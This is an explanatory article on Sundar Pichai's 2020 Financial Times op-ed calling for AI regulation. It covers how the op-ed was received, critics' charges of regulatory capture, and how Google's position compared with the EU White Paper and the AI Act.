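# Sundar Pichai's 2020 Financial Times article calling for AI regulation

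## What did Pichai call for in January 2020, and why then?

On 19 January 2020, the Financial Times published *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, an opinion article by Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Pichai wrote that artificial intelligence (AI) "needs to be regulated" and asked governments for rules that balance harms against benefits, build on existing law, allow for differences between industries and align across countries. He was writing almost three years before ChatGPT came out, and had in mind systems that read medical scans, forecast rain or recognise faces.

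### Brussels and Washington in January 2020

Pichai had run Google since 2015 but took over Alphabet only in December 2019. *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* (9to5Google, 2020) described his Financial Times article as his "first big public move" in the new post. Ursula von der Leyen also took office that December as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. She had pledged to bring forward legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI within her first 100 days, as quoted in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence* (Gasparotti and Harta, 2020), an analysis for the think tank cep.

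The Commission planned to set out its thinking in a White Paper in February 2020, but a draft got out first. *The Regulation of AI*, by Mason Hayes & Curran, dates the draft to mid-December 2019. Claims Journal (2020) carried Bloomberg's report on it on 16 January, three days before Pichai's article.

In the draft, the Commission accepted that much EU law already applied to AI but doubted that this was enough. Nixon Peabody's *EU Commission grapples with regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020) quotes the draft as saying that existing law "might not fully cover all of the specific risks". Gasparotti and Harta give their own examples of the gaps. A self-driving car that loses its connection also loses its information about the road ahead. A fitness watch may meet the safety rules when sold, then keep learning from mostly active and healthy wearers and end up pushing an old or unfit one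 too hard. An applicant rejected by hiring software may have no way to find out whether the software discriminated.

The Commission listed five options, which Stolton, in *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, described for the news site Euractiv:

1. Voluntary labelling. Developers who chose to meet requirements for ethical and trustworthy AI would earn a label, with binding conditions attached.
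2. Requirements for public authorities and for facial recognition. Government departments would follow minimum standards when they used automated decision systems, much as a Canadian directive already required. A temporary ban on facial recognition in public places also came under this heading.
3. Binding requirements for high-risk applications of AI, and for no others.
4. Amendments to EU safety and liability law, including the directives on product safety, machinery, radio equipment and product liability.
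5. Governance, meaning public oversight in which national authorities enforce the rules and cooperate with one another.

The Commission thought a combination of options 3, 4 and 5 was the most likely. It had in mind a "horizontal instrument" on transparency and accountability, and targeted changes to the safety and liability directives. Horizontal rules apply to AI in every field, while sectoral rules cover one field, such as medical devices. Option 3 also takes a risk-based approach, in which lawmakers sort the uses of AI by risk and place strict duties only on the riskier ones.

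Such an approach depends heavily on what counts as high risk, and accounts of the draft differ on this. The Commission considered whether the application belonged to a sensitive sector, such as healthcare, transport, policing or the courts, and whether it could have legal effects for someone or threaten injury, death or significant material damage. Stolton reported that meeting either criterion was enough. Gasparotti and Harta understood the draft to require both, at least in the one definition it offered. Software that books hospital appointments would probably count as high-risk on Stolton's reading but not on theirs. According to Mondaq, the final White Paper required both but allowed exceptions.

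Shortly before Pichai's article, on 7 January 2020, the White House released draft guidance and gave the public 60 days to comment, as Covington's *AI Update* (2020) reported. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020), acting director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, told the heads of all federal agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. They should compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, and consider a new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. They should also sort applications into tiers by risk, "including the option of not regulating". Where state laws were inconsistent or burdensome enough to prevent a national market, agencies might use their federal authority to override them, which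 lawyers call pre-emption.

Vought left room for regulation. His ten principles covered fairness, disclosure and safety, and he called targeted conformity assessment (checks that a product meets set requirements) "essential" to a flexible system. He also asked agencies to work with other countries towards consistent rules. Vought issued the final memorandum on 17 November 2020. The American and European drafts both sorted AI by risk, but an American agency had to justify a new rule before writing one, while the Commission already expected to write a binding law for high-risk uses.

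Pichai's article came out on a Sunday. On the Monday he was in Brussels to give a speech, and Drozdiak (2020), in *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’*, reported that he was also due to meet Margrethe Vestager. As the EU's competition commissioner, Vestager had imposed antitrust fines of more than €8 billion on Google, which Google was challenging. She now also oversaw digital policy, including the plans for AI legislation. AP, in *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020), suggested that the company might be hoping to head off a broad crackdown. The evidence for that is mostly the timing, which is suggestive. Von der Leyen had promised a law regardless of Google's view, so a company in Google's position had more to gain by arguing about what the rules should say than by opposing them.

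### The argument of the article

Pichai began with his childhood in India, where the telephone saved his family long trips to the hospital for test results. He then described Google's work on AI. Nature had just published the company's research on a model that helps doctors spot breast cancer in mammograms. Google was also producing very local rainfall forecasts, and the Lufthansa Group was testing Google's AI as a way to reduce flight delays.

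He contrasted these with older inventions that had done harm as well as good. Combustion engines caused more accidents, and the internet made misinformation easier to spread. His examples of harm from AI were deepfakes, which are fabricated video or audio, and "nefarious uses of facial recognition". Both involve people using AI for bad ends. He gave no example of a system that does harm in ordinary use, such as the hiring software that worried Gasparotti and Harta. He did mention bias later in the article, but as something Google's internal rules help the company avoid.

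He concluded from this that companies cannot build a technology and "let market forces decide how it will be used". He offered little argument for this beyond saying that no one company or industry could solve the coming problems alone. His examples suggest the standard argument that competition between sellers does not prevent harm to people who aren't their customers. The person whose face appears in a deepfake did not buy the software, so the seller doesn't lose a customer when that person is harmed.

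Pichai's first remedy was action by companies themselves. In June 2018 Google had published AI Principles that set out seven objectives (including avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and being accountable to people) and four kinds of application it would not pursue. The principles came out of a staff revolt over the AI Google had developed for Project Maven, a US military project that analysed drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project and dozens resigned.

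Pichai's article summarised Google's 2018 list of exclusions loosely. He wrote that Google would not design or deploy AI "to support mass surveillance or violate human rights". The 2018 text ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", which is a different test, because a government might defend a very large surveillance programme as consistent with those norms. He also left out weapons, the subject of the protest. The first of the four exclusions covered technologies likely to cause overall harm, but it allowed Google to proceed where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Pichai would ask governments to weigh benefits and risks in a similar way.

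Pichai wrote that principles "that remain on paper are meaningless", and he pointed to Google's fairness tests and to independent human-rights assessments of new products. He wanted every company that develops AI tools to adopt its own principles and review processes. But Google had written its commitments itself and could rewrite them, as it did in 2025.

Only then did Pichai turn to the state, writing that "Government regulation will also play an important role." He argued that lawmakers need not start from scratch, because existing rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since 2018, could be a "strong foundation". The GDPR tightly controls automated decisions that use personal data, according to Mondaq, and it limits the processing of biometric data, including facial images, to identify people. So it covers much of what worried Pichai about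 facial recognition. But it applies only to personal data, and some AI systems, such as those that forecast rain, may use none. Google already had to comply with the GDPR, so an AI law based on it would presumably have cost the company less than an unfamiliar one.

Pichai wrote that good rules would consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability. Explainability means that someone can give a reason for what an AI system did. Pichai did not go into how much explanation a law should demand, but Google had argued in *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, a January 2019 white paper, that this depends on the stakes. Little explanation is needed when an AI system assigns restaurant tables, since an unhappy diner can ask for another table or leave. A decision in a parole hearing needs far more explanation, because the prisoner cannot go elsewhere and will find the decision hard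 to contest.

Pichai wrote that sensible regulation should be "proportionate", balancing "potential harms, especially in high-risk areas, with social opportunities". Under this approach, the burden of a rule should fit the harm that a use of AI could do, and regulators should also count the benefits that the rule might prevent.

He then gave two examples of how this would differ by industry. For medical devices, including AI-assisted heart monitors, he considered existing frameworks "good starting points". Regulators already test and approve such devices, and adding AI to a monitor does not change which agency is responsible for it. For self-driving vehicles, he said governments would have to establish new rules. Traffic law generally assumes a human driver, and no established body of law covered cars without one. New rules would also have suited Alphabet, which owns the self-driving company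 Waymo, because even if they imposed burdens, they could give it a legal way to put driverless cars on public roads.

Pichai wrote that regulation "can provide broad guidance while allowing for tailored implementation in different sectors". This describes two layers, a horizontal one for all AI and a specific one for each sector. He did not say whether the horizontal layer would be binding. If it would, his scheme is fairly close to the Commission's horizontal instrument with adjustments to existing directives. If it is only advice, the binding rules are all sectoral and his scheme is closer to Vought's. Later in 2020, Google leaned towards the second reading. In *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020), it wrote that AI regulation is "often better addressed through sectoral approaches" than through horizontal ones, and described the common layer as guidance on good processes.

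Pichai also called international alignment "critical" to making global standards work, and said it would require agreement on core values. He did not say which values, or whether Europe should move towards the United States or the reverse. Google sells the same services on both sides of the Atlantic, so the gap between the two January drafts was a practical problem for the company. Pichai ended the article by writing that AI could improve billions of lives, and that "the biggest risk may be failing to do so".

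### The speech of 20 January

The next day Pichai gave a keynote, *Partnering with Europe on responsible AI* (2020), at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank. Much of it repeated the article, including the heart monitors and the self-driving cars. He added that Google had released open datasets to help researchers detect deepfakes, and that its cloud business was not offering general-purpose facial recognition tools while it worked out safeguards. According to AFP's *Google chief urges ‘proportionate’ AI regulation* (2020), he also argued that companies like his should have a say in the rules, since "going it alone won't work for anyone".

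Pichai's article and his prepared remarks differ in wording in a way that matters for the policy. In the article, the potential harms weigh most in "high-risk areas". *Google owner calls for 'proportionate approach' to AI regulation* (Foo and Chalmers, 2020) quotes the prepared remarks, in which Pichai said that regulators should balance harms against opportunities, especially in areas "that are high risk and high value".

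The addition complicates the usual logic of a risk-based approach, in which a finding of high risk triggers strict duties, as it did in the Commission's draft. Pichai treated the same finding as a reason to look harder at the benefits too, because the uses that can do the most harm are often the ones that can do the most good. Google explained the idea more fully in its 2020 paper. Regulators should compare an AI system with the "non-use scenario", meaning what happens if nobody uses it, and should measure it against the human process it replaces instead of against perfection. If an AI system misses some tumours but fewer than doctors do, a regulator who looks only at its errors may keep it out of hospitals, and more patients will go undiagnosed. This is a serious argument, and Vought had made much the same one in the American draft. It works best where someone has measured how well people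 do the job. It is less help with facial recognition in a public square, where the system may replace no human process and the alternative is that nobody identifies the passers-by.

### What Pichai left out

Pichai did not say who should enforce the rules, what penalty a company should face for breaking them, or who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. He wrote of "high-risk areas" without defining them. He did not ask governments to ban any use of AI, and the only forbidden uses in the article are those Google had ruled out for itself.

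Nobody expects draft clauses in a short newspaper column, but Pichai's speech was longer, and AP noted that he made no specific proposals there either. The Commission had already taken up four of these five gaps in its leaked draft. It set out options on governance and liability, tried to define high risk and considered banning facial recognition.

Google had set out its position on liability at length in the 2019 white paper. It argued that people or organisations, never the machine, must always be responsible for what an AI system does. It opposed a general move to strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm even without being at fault, because developers might then have to pay for problems they did not know about and could not influence. It wanted governments to change general liability law only after thorough research had shown that existing law fails, and otherwise to fill gaps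 one sector at a time. It also suggested caps on liability, and compulsory insurance where blame is costly to establish. Google was responding in part to the Commission, which was considering whether to count stand-alone software as a "product" and so bring AI under strict liability. A similar question about AI systems was still open in the draft of January 2020. Google and the Commission were therefore likely to disagree about liability, which Pichai's article did not address.

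The white paper was also more definite about limits. Google suggested that governments might define "red-line areas" in which a human must take part, such as judgments of criminal guilt and some life-altering medical decisions. It wrote that letting companies decide on the most contentious uses, such as new weapons or technology that ends anonymity in a crowd, "would be undemocratic". This is a stronger case against relying on companies than anything in Pichai's article.

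Pichai's January 2020 article differed from Google's earlier position mainly in its emphasis and the seniority of its author. A year earlier, Google had written in a white paper that self-regulation and co-regulation, in which industry and government share the work of making and applying rules, would suffice "in the vast majority of instances". Pichai dropped that sentence and instead said plainly that AI needs regulation. Most of the rest was already in the white paper, including the reliance on existing sectoral law, the call for international norms and the remark about not starting from scratch.

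The two positions are compatible if existing law counts as regulation. Someone can believe both that AI must be regulated and that medical regulators, privacy law and the courts already do most of the regulating. Google seems to have seen it that way. Its 2020 paper repeated that AI is too important not to regulate, and a few pages later recommended that policymakers explore "self- and co-regulatory frameworks".

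## How was the article received?

Journalists who wrote about Pichai's article argued about whether he had really proposed any regulation and why the head of Google would ask for it. Few disputed that AI needed regulation.

### Vagueness and weak limits

In a Washington Post analysis, *Google's Sundar Pichai is the latest tech titan to embrace regulation*, Zakrzewski (2020) reported that critics had panned the article for lacking specifics. Zakrzewski added that calling for regulation was only a first step and that deciding on the rules was an entirely different challenge. In The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai says AI should be regulated, asks governments to step up*, Ivan Mehta wanted "better suggestions" from Pichai and repeated others' proposal for an independent watchdog of experts to point out malpractice by companies. Mehta also doubted that governments could write rules fast enough, since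 they were still scrambling to deal with deepfakes.

The complaint is a fair criticism of the article, because Pichai named no duty that a company would have to meet. But Google had published a much more detailed white paper in 2019, which Pichai could have pointed readers to, so the complaint is less fair to the company.

Other technology executives had asked for regulation before Pichai, and some were more specific. In 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for new laws on elections, harmful content, privacy and data portability (users' ability to take their data to another service), as Ruadhán Mac Cormaic recalled in The Irish Times' *We must beware Big Tech companies seeking regulation*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted safeguards on facial recognition to limit surveillance and bias. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had called for a federal law to expand consumers'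 rights over their data, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Tech Giants' New Appeal to Governments* (2020), and Zakrzewski noted that Cook directed policymakers' attention to data brokers and free services that depend on personal data.

Zuckerberg and Smith asked for rules on things their own companies did. Cook's proposals would have hurt other companies more than Apple, which makes most of its money by selling devices. Pichai's request was the broadest of the four, so it is also the hardest to hold him to.

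Natasha Lomas argued in TechCrunch that Pichai wanted a weak framework with no hard limits, and that he presented inaction as the greater danger. The Verge's *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says there is ‘no question’* similarly said his cautious approach "might not see many significant controls placed on AI".

Lomas was right that Pichai asked for no hard limits, if a hard limit means a use that the law forbids whatever its benefits. He proposed weighing harms against opportunities, and a company can always argue under that test that the opportunities are larger than they look.

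Her point about inaction needs more care. Pichai was warning against failing to use AI to improve lives, not defending a failure to regulate it. But he ended on the risk of too little AI, and a lawmaker who took his last lines literally would start with a presumption in favour of the technology. The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) answered that "endangering billions of lives is a bigger risk than failing to improve them", though neither side estimated the two risks.

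### Google's interest in the rules

Many commentators suspected Pichai's motives. A writer at The Next Web thought the article read "like a preemptive strike" and called it a warning against regulation presented as a call for it. The San Francisco Chronicle's editorial board, in *Why Does Google Want Government to Regulate AI?* (carried by Government Technology), thought one big reason for his call was "to head off the kind of regulation he doesn't want". The Wall Street Journal reported that technology executives now saw new regulation as inevitable and hoped to shape it. They also feared a patchwork of different laws around the world, and may have hoped that rules on privacy and AI would prevent antitrust action.

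Pichai did little to hide Google's interest in influencing regulation. He noted that the EU and the US were already drafting proposals, and he offered regulators Google's "expertise, experience and tools". Trying to influence a law that is coming anyway is ordinary lobbying, but it becomes a problem if it makes the law worse for everyone else. The critics had some reasons to expect that.

The Next Web argued that Pichai wanted governments to regulate his competitors' AI and leave his alone. Google had no business in deepfakes, and Amazon, Palantir and Microsoft were well ahead of it in surveillance. This is a good observation about the harms Pichai listed, but it doesn't fit the industries he discussed, since Alphabet was developing medical AI and self-driving cars. More strikingly, Pichai did not mention advertising, search or YouTube, the business that earned most of Google's money, and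 where he brought up misinformation he blamed the internet in general.

In Battelle Media's *Sundar Pichai in the FT*, the technology journalist John Battelle called most of the article "pretty weak sauce", but he singled out Pichai's line about market forces. He wished that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple had taken that view before they built "surveillance capitalism", the business of collecting data on people's behaviour and profiting from it. He also observed that a paywalled newspaper on an American holiday weekend is a poor way to reach the public, but that Wall Street reads the Financial Times and the world's most powerful people were gathering in Davos that week for the World Economic Forum.

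Battelle found a real inconsistency, but it counts against Google's record more than against the sentence he quoted. If market forces should not determine how AI is used, they should not determine how Google uses it to target advertising, although Pichai did not draw that conclusion.

Critics also suspected that regulation would protect Google from smaller rivals. Complying with a law involves large fixed costs, such as lawyers and record-keeping systems, which a big company can spread over far more sales than a start-up can. Emil Protalinski, in VentureBeat's *Why Google is really calling for AI regulation*, found it telling that Pichai pointed to the GDPR as an example, since many privacy advocates considered it "a boon for Google and Facebook". Kharpal (2020), in *Big Tech’s calls for more regulation offers a chance*, a commentary for CNBC, argued that the cost of the GDPR had helped the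 two companies strengthen their hold on European advertising, and that AI rules could do the same. Mac Cormaic cited a precedent from the tobacco industry, where Philip Morris, with half of the US cigarette market, supported restrictions on advertising partly because they would stop competitors from reducing its share.

Protalinski overstated his case a little when he called the GDPR the only example in the article, since Pichai also wanted to build on the rules for medical devices. Neither Protalinski nor Kharpal gave figures for the GDPR's effect on the market.

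Google's lobbying record is a stronger basis for criticism. Protalinski cited a Washington Post count in which technology companies had spent nearly half a billion dollars on lobbying in the United States over a decade, about $150 million of it from Google. According to The Wall Street Journal, some of this money went toward shaping a new privacy law in California, on which Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others spent heavily. They succeeded in keeping out a broader right for consumers to sue over the use of their data. So Google had recently worked to weaken roughly the kind of law its chief executive was now praising.

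Still, a company can want a rule for selfish reasons and be right that the rule is needed. Protalinski himself "absolutely" believed in ground rules for AI, on issues from bias in lending to facial recognition. Zakrzewski pointed out that companies have a financial motive to want their rivals held to the same ethical guidelines. If Google refuses to sell a dangerous product and a competitor sells it instead, Google loses the revenue and the public is no safer. A law binding both companies would benefit both Google and the public.

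The Chronicle's board objected that Google had been offering its own AI principles as a framework for governments, and that no company should write its own rules. But critics tended to overlook Pichai's concession that no company or industry could solve the coming problems alone, which is a reason for outsiders to write the rules.

### The ban on facial recognition

The day after the article appeared, Pichai came closer to endorsing a hard limit than he had in the article itself. The temporary ban in the Commission's leaked draft would have stopped public and private actors from using facial recognition in public spaces for a fixed period, "e.g. 3–5 years", while the Commission worked out how to assess and manage the risks. Stolton reported that the ban could have disrupted Germany's plan to install automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports.

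The Commission was lukewarm from the start about its own idea of a five-year ban on facial recognition in public areas. In its draft, it warned that such a ban "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". According to Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas*, the Commission preferred for the time being to concentrate on fully implementing the GDPR.

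Facial recognition was also in the news because the New York Times had that weekend published Kashmir Hill's investigation of Clearview AI, a small company whose app could use a photograph of a stranger to find other pictures of them online. Pixel Envy's *An Investigation Into Clearview AI* quotes Hill's account of the company's database, which Clearview said held more than three billion images scraped from Facebook, Google's YouTube and other sites. More than 600 law enforcement agencies were reportedly working with the company. Hill also reported that Google and other companies able to release such a tool had held back on ethical grounds. Zakrzewski recalled that in 2011 Google's then chairman had called it the one technology the company had resisted, because people could use it "in a very bad way".

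The pause on general-purpose facial recognition tools that Pichai mentioned in his speech was a narrower commitment. Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) reported that Google announced it in December 2018. The pause had no end date, and "general-purpose" left room for more limited tools.

After his keynote at the think tank Bruegel, Pichai spoke with its director, Guntram Wolff. Asked about facial recognition at the event, Pichai said that governments should tackle it "sooner rather than later" and provide a framework. The Japan Times quoted him as saying that this could happen at once, "but maybe there's a waiting period" before people give serious thought to the technology's uses, and that it was "up to governments to chart the course".

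Reuters' *Google CEO backs temporary ban on facial-recognition technology* (2020) presented Pichai's comments on a temporary ban as support for the EU proposal, and other outlets repeated this. That reading is generous, since Pichai said "maybe", named no length of time and left the decision to governments. The quotation also leaves unclear whether he meant waiting to use the technology or waiting to regulate it, though the first makes more sense in a discussion of a moratorium. The Verge more carefully wrote that he had suggested a temporary ban "might be welcome".

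Smith openly opposed a ban. He compared it to using a meat cleaver where a scalpel would do, citing charities that use facial recognition to find missing children. He wanted lawmakers to identify specific problems first and then write rules to prevent mass surveillance. He also argued that the only way to improve a technology is to use it, which is a weak argument when the people affected by its errors haven't agreed to take part. Google's 2018 announcement had listed finding missing persons among the technology's benefits, so Google and Microsoft did not disagree about what it could do. Unlike Google, however, Microsoft and Amazon were selling facial recognition, and the Chronicle's board observed that Google "might be just fine" with a ban that would fall on its rivals.

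Civil-liberties campaigners welcomed Pichai's support. Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union said he was "right to back a temporary ban" on facial recognition, according to SC Media's *Alphabet CEO supports EU push to temporarily ban facial recognition*. Guliani also called on the United States to halt police use of the technology immediately, which Pichai had not done.

By February the Commission had dropped the idea of a facial recognition ban. A new draft left member states to decide how and when to allow the technology, and recommended that independent bodies assess each proposed public use. *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, quoted one person familiar with the earlier draft who said the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed a ban. Another said "the security community"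 opposed it because they considered the technology a good tool. Stephanie Hare, a researcher on biometric technology, said she was "appalled" and accused the Commission of getting cold feet.

The final White Paper of 19 February contained no moratorium. The Commission instead treated remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by their faces or other physical features) as high-risk in every sector, according to Mayer Brown's *EU Commission Publishes Its White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Vestager promised a broad debate on which circumstances, "if any", might justify it. Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* reported that Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, wanted the EU to prevent the deployment of mass surveillance technologies whose effects nobody fully understood.

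Lomas's criticism therefore stands, with the small qualification that Pichai was willing to consider a limit when asked about one. That limit was temporary, governments would have to choose it, and Google had already given up the sales it would have prevented.

### Regulatory capture

Protalinski and Kharpal feared what academics call regulatory capture, in which regulation is shaped to serve the regulated companies more than the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form when he argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) more cautiously presents capture as a tendency for rules to drift towards the preferences of concentrated industries, which does not make all regulation futile. The tendency is stronger where technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources and the industry knows much more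 than its regulators. All three conditions applied to AI in 2020, and the last makes Pichai's offer of expertise both useful and risky for a regulator.

Ernesto Dal Bó, in a 2006 review that *Law Proofing the Future* cites, defines regulatory capture broadly, as any process through which special interests affect state intervention. By that definition, a chief executive's article and a charity's campaign are both at least attempts at capture. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, defines it more narrowly, as occurring only when regulators advance the interests of an industry or another special interest instead of the public interest.

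The stricter definition of capture is more useful, but it requires evidence of more than a motive. An investigator would need to know what the regulator originally intended, what the company asked for, whether the rule then moved in that direction, and whether the public ended up worse off. The facial recognition episode does not meet this definition of capture by Google, because the Commission moved away from the ban that Pichai had seemed to welcome, and the opposition that insiders described came from people concerned with security.

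Research on companies that ask for regulation supports some of the critics' suspicions. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), a study of public consultations, notes that businesses have consistently called for more AI regulation than existed while also lobbying the EU to lighten the burden. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), based on interviews, found that companies sometimes do more than the law requires to show regulators that self-regulation is enough and to be included in policy discussions. The long passage on Google's principles in Pichai's article could serve the same purposes. But one interviewee gave a more innocent reason, that stricter rules might come and it was easier to be ready.

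Vipra and Korinek (2023) wrote *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* for the Brookings Institution, a think tank that receives money from Google. They warn that Google's and OpenAI's calls for regulation could cement the two companies' position, because smaller companies find compliance harder. Their example is Pichai's use of the GDPR as a template. They attribute the claim about his motive to "some analysts", citing Protalinski's column. The paper gives an economic explanation of why the worry is plausible, but no new evidence that Pichai had this aim or that the GDPR had this effect. Vipra and Korinek still recommend regulating the makers of the most advanced models somewhat like public utilities, while watching for lobbying that keeps competitors out.

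*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, argues that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for rules that shut out competitors, and that large firms have more often turned existing regulation to their advantage. If so, the critics were probably wrong to suspect Google of seeking new rules to keep competitors out, but they still had reason to scrutinize Pichai's preference for laws that Google already knew how to work under.

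## How did the proposal compare with the rules the EU wrote?

Pichai asked for rules in proportion to risk but did not say which uses of AI he considered risky. The EU began to answer that question a month later in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and settled it four years later in the AI Act. The Act follows the general principles of Pichai's article fairly closely. It follows Google's detailed requests less closely, because it is a single binding law for every sector and covers uses, such as hiring, that no regulator was checking beforehand.

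### The White Paper's test for high risk

The European Commission proposed to treat an AI application as high-risk when both its sector and its use involved significant risks. The law would list the risky sectors in full, and the Commission suggested healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control and the courts. Regulators would judge the use by its possible effects on people. A use might qualify if it could affect someone's legal rights, cause injury, death or significant damage, or have effects that people could not reasonably avoid.

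The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system, which would not be high-risk. Healthcare is a risky sector, but a scheduling fault does not normally endanger anyone enough to justify a law. Software that looks for tumours in the hospital's scans presumably would be high-risk.

Requiring both conditions spares many harmless systems from strict duties, but it misses dangerous uses in unlisted sectors. The Commission therefore made exceptions for recruitment, uses that affected workers' rights, and remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance, all of which it would treat as high-risk in any sector. Without the recruitment exception, a supermarket chain could have screened job applicants with AI and faced none of the new duties, because retail was not among the suggested sectors.

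Pichai visited Brussels after the draft leaked and before the White Paper came out. If Stolton read the draft correctly, the Commission narrowed its test in those weeks by requiring both criteria instead of either one, which a company like Google would have welcomed. But the timing does not show that Pichai persuaded anyone, and by Gasparotti and Harta's reading, the Commission did not narrow the test.

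For high-risk applications, the European Commission proposed six kinds of requirement:

- Training data. Developers would use data broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid illegal discrimination.
- Records. They would document the data and the way they built and tested the system, and sometimes keep the data itself.
- Information. Buyers would learn what the system is for, how accurate it should be and under what conditions it works.
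- Robustness and accuracy. The system would have to give reproducible results, cope with errors and resist attack.
- Human oversight. A person might have to approve every refusal of social security benefits, while a bank could refuse a credit card automatically if a person could review the decision later.
- Remote biometric identification. This would have specific requirements of its own.

The Commission also wanted a conformity assessment before anyone could sell or use the system. Inspectors might test the system and examine its algorithms and training data, and a developer whose data fell short might have to retrain the system. Systems that keep learning might need further checks later. Where EU law already required such checks, as it does for many products, the AI assessment would become part of them. Pichai could have agreed with that, since he wanted to build on the existing rules for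 medical devices. But he had not said what should happen to AI that no existing check covered, and the Commission thought the EU might have to create new checks for it.

Pichai and the Commission also differed on international alignment. Pichai wanted governments to agree on core values, while the Commission would apply its requirements to every company that sold AI in the EU, wherever it was based, and promised to "strive to export its values across the world".

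### Google's reply

Google answered the Commission's public consultation on 28 May 2020 with a 45-page submission. *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*, Google's summary of the submission, welcomed the Commission's "proportionate, risk-based approach" but asked for changes to several of its main parts.

Google wanted a narrower definition of AI. According to Rappler, it complained that the Commission's definition "effectively puts all contemporary software potentially in scope". Google had a point, because the Commission had named data and algorithms as the main elements of AI, and nearly all software has both. But the strict duties would have applied only to high-risk applications, so a broad definition would mainly have extended them to simple software with a serious purpose, such as a basic scoring formula that can reject a job applicant as unfairly as a sophisticated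 model can.

Google also asked for a "more carefully nuanced" definition of high risk. Its undated paper *Recommendations for Regulating AI* gives an idea of what that could mean. Regulators would grade both the severity of a possible harm and its likelihood, so a catastrophic but very unlikely harm could count as high-risk, and so could a minor but very likely one. They would also consider what would be lost by not using AI. This approach could bring more uses of AI under the law as well as exclude some. One of Google's examples is online shopping, which seems low-risk, though a seller might use AI for discriminatory profiling. Under the White Paper's test, that use might well not have counted as high-risk.

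Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute likewise asked the Commission to define risk by likelihood and severity. They called the Commission's two criteria reasonable and its exceptions sensible, but wanted extra factors for applications with large-scale effects. One possible example is a video recommendation system, which may do little harm to any one viewer but still influence what millions of people see. The media was not among the Commission's suggested sectors.

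The Scottish Government, in *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, found the test for high-risk applications clear but thought its simplicity might cause trouble in complex cases. SHERPA, a research project that promoted ethical AI, was also concerned about the proposed way of assessing high-risk applications, and about AI's effects on the distribution of wealth and power. Such effects usually come from many systems together, so a test of one application at a time will tend to miss them.

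Google's biggest disagreement with the Commission was over who should check a system before launch. Google wanted to expand existing review procedures to cover AI. For the "(probably) rare" high-risk applications that no existing rule clearly covered, it proposed that companies follow official guidance to assess their own systems and document the risks, possibly with further scrutiny after launch. Google's approach is close to what the Commission wanted for a heart monitor, but very different for a CV-screening tool, which no product regulator reviews before an employer buys it.

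Such cases are probably not rare. The European Commission pointed out that general EU safety law covered products but not services, and that outside a few sectors it was unclear whether it covered stand-alone software. Google could reply that discrimination law binds employers whether or not they use AI, and its *Recommendations* argued that new rules may be unnecessary where that law is clear. But a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before complaining about it, and many AI systems are too opaque for an outsider to prove it. A check before launch does not depend on the victim finding out. Google's paper also suggested periodic independent audits of companies' governance processes. That is better than self-assessment alone, although a company with sound processes can still produce a biased system.

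Foo reported for Reuters that Google wanted the EU to fill any gaps with "practical, principles-based rules" that built on existing legislation. Google also opposed mandatory requirements for training data, which it thought would conflict with privacy and copyright law. Representative data was one of the Commission's main safeguards against discrimination, so accepting this objection would have weakened the Commission's proposal considerably.

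The Commission was considering whether to make it easier for people to prove that AI had harmed them, and Google asked it to keep the existing liability framework. After the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Google repeated the argument at greater length in its *Consultation on the inception impact assessment for adapting liability rules*. It called Europe's liability framework "fit for purpose" and renewed its 2019 objection to strict liability, under which a developer might have to pay if, for example, someone mistranslated medical advice with a translation tool never meant for medicine. Google would accept treating software as something like a product if it works like one and can injure people or damage property, as medical-device software can.

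Google also wanted the EU to wait and see what problems remained under the AI Act, because the Act would make developers of high-risk AI document their systems. This was a reasonable suggestion in 2021, but the EU has since postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, so injured people would have been waiting for documents that the Act did not yet require. The EU went ahead and adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

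### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, published in its final form in July 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses outright. Pichai's article did not propose any outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and, with narrow exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.

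Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth began on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Pichai had named deepfakes as a harm in 2020, and this ban covers some of the worst. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban, applies it to tools intended to produce such material. Other tools are also banned if such output is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

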